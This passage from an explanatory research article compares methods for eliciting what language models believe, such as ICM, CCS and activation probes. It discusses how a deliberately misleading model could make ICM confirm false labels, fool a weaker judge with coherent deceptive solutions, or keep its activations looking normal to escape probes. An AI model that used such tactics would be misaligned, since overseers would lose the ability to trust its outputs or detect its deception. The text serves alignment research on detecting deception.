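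Unanswerable questions can also affect the labels of answerable ones. ICM has to label every example "True" or "False", and it may label an unanswerable question according to popular opinion. In the example with disputed claims, suppose that such a label has probability 0.95 if the labels follow belief and 0.50 if they follow the truth. Each such label multiplies the odds on belief by 1.9, so eight of them would outweigh a prompt that favored truth by 100 to 1. Removing unanswerable questions before the search, or allowing a third label, should reduce this effect, but both require a way to recognize these questions.

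### Average cases and models that try to mislead

How much these weaknesses matter depends on the goal. Christiano and colleagues want a worst-case solution, one that works however training shapes the model, so they reject any strategy for which they can describe a plausible failure. Fabien Roger, a coauthor of the tests on unanswerable questions, sees ICM and CCS as aimed at an average case of the problem of finding out what a model believes in areas without correct labels. By that standard, a method that usually finds the truth is valuable even if it could sometimes find what humans believe instead. Roger's enthusiasm for ICM as a practical solution depends on how it performs when a model knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else.

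ICM's benchmarks don't test that situation, and a model that deliberately misleads people would make it harder still. Canavan and colleagues leave such models out of their study. ICM is especially vulnerable to them because it takes both the labels and the score from the model's own output. If a model consistently assigned high probability to false labels that served some purpose, those labels would be easy to predict from one another, and repeating the search or combining several runs would only confirm them. Base models may be less likely to do this than models trained with rewards, which is one reason to run the search before any such training.

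Using a separate model to compute the score removes the misleading model's direct control over it. Qiu and colleagues did this by having a small model judge GPT-5's solutions, and honest solutions supported one another better than deceptive ones. But a weaker judge can recognize only the contradictions it understands, and deceptive solutions that fit together as well as the honest ones would pass.

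Methods that read activations don't rely on the model's output. In the quirky models, they often recovered the correct answer when Bob's was wrong. Mallen and colleagues also tried flagging suspicious answers without working out the correct ones. They recorded the probes' usual outputs in every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on each new question departed from that pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, using no examples of untruthful behavior. The result may partly reflect detection of the change of name. The quirky models also had no incentive to conceal latent knowledge, whereas a model that could predict the use of probes might learn to keep its activations looking normal.
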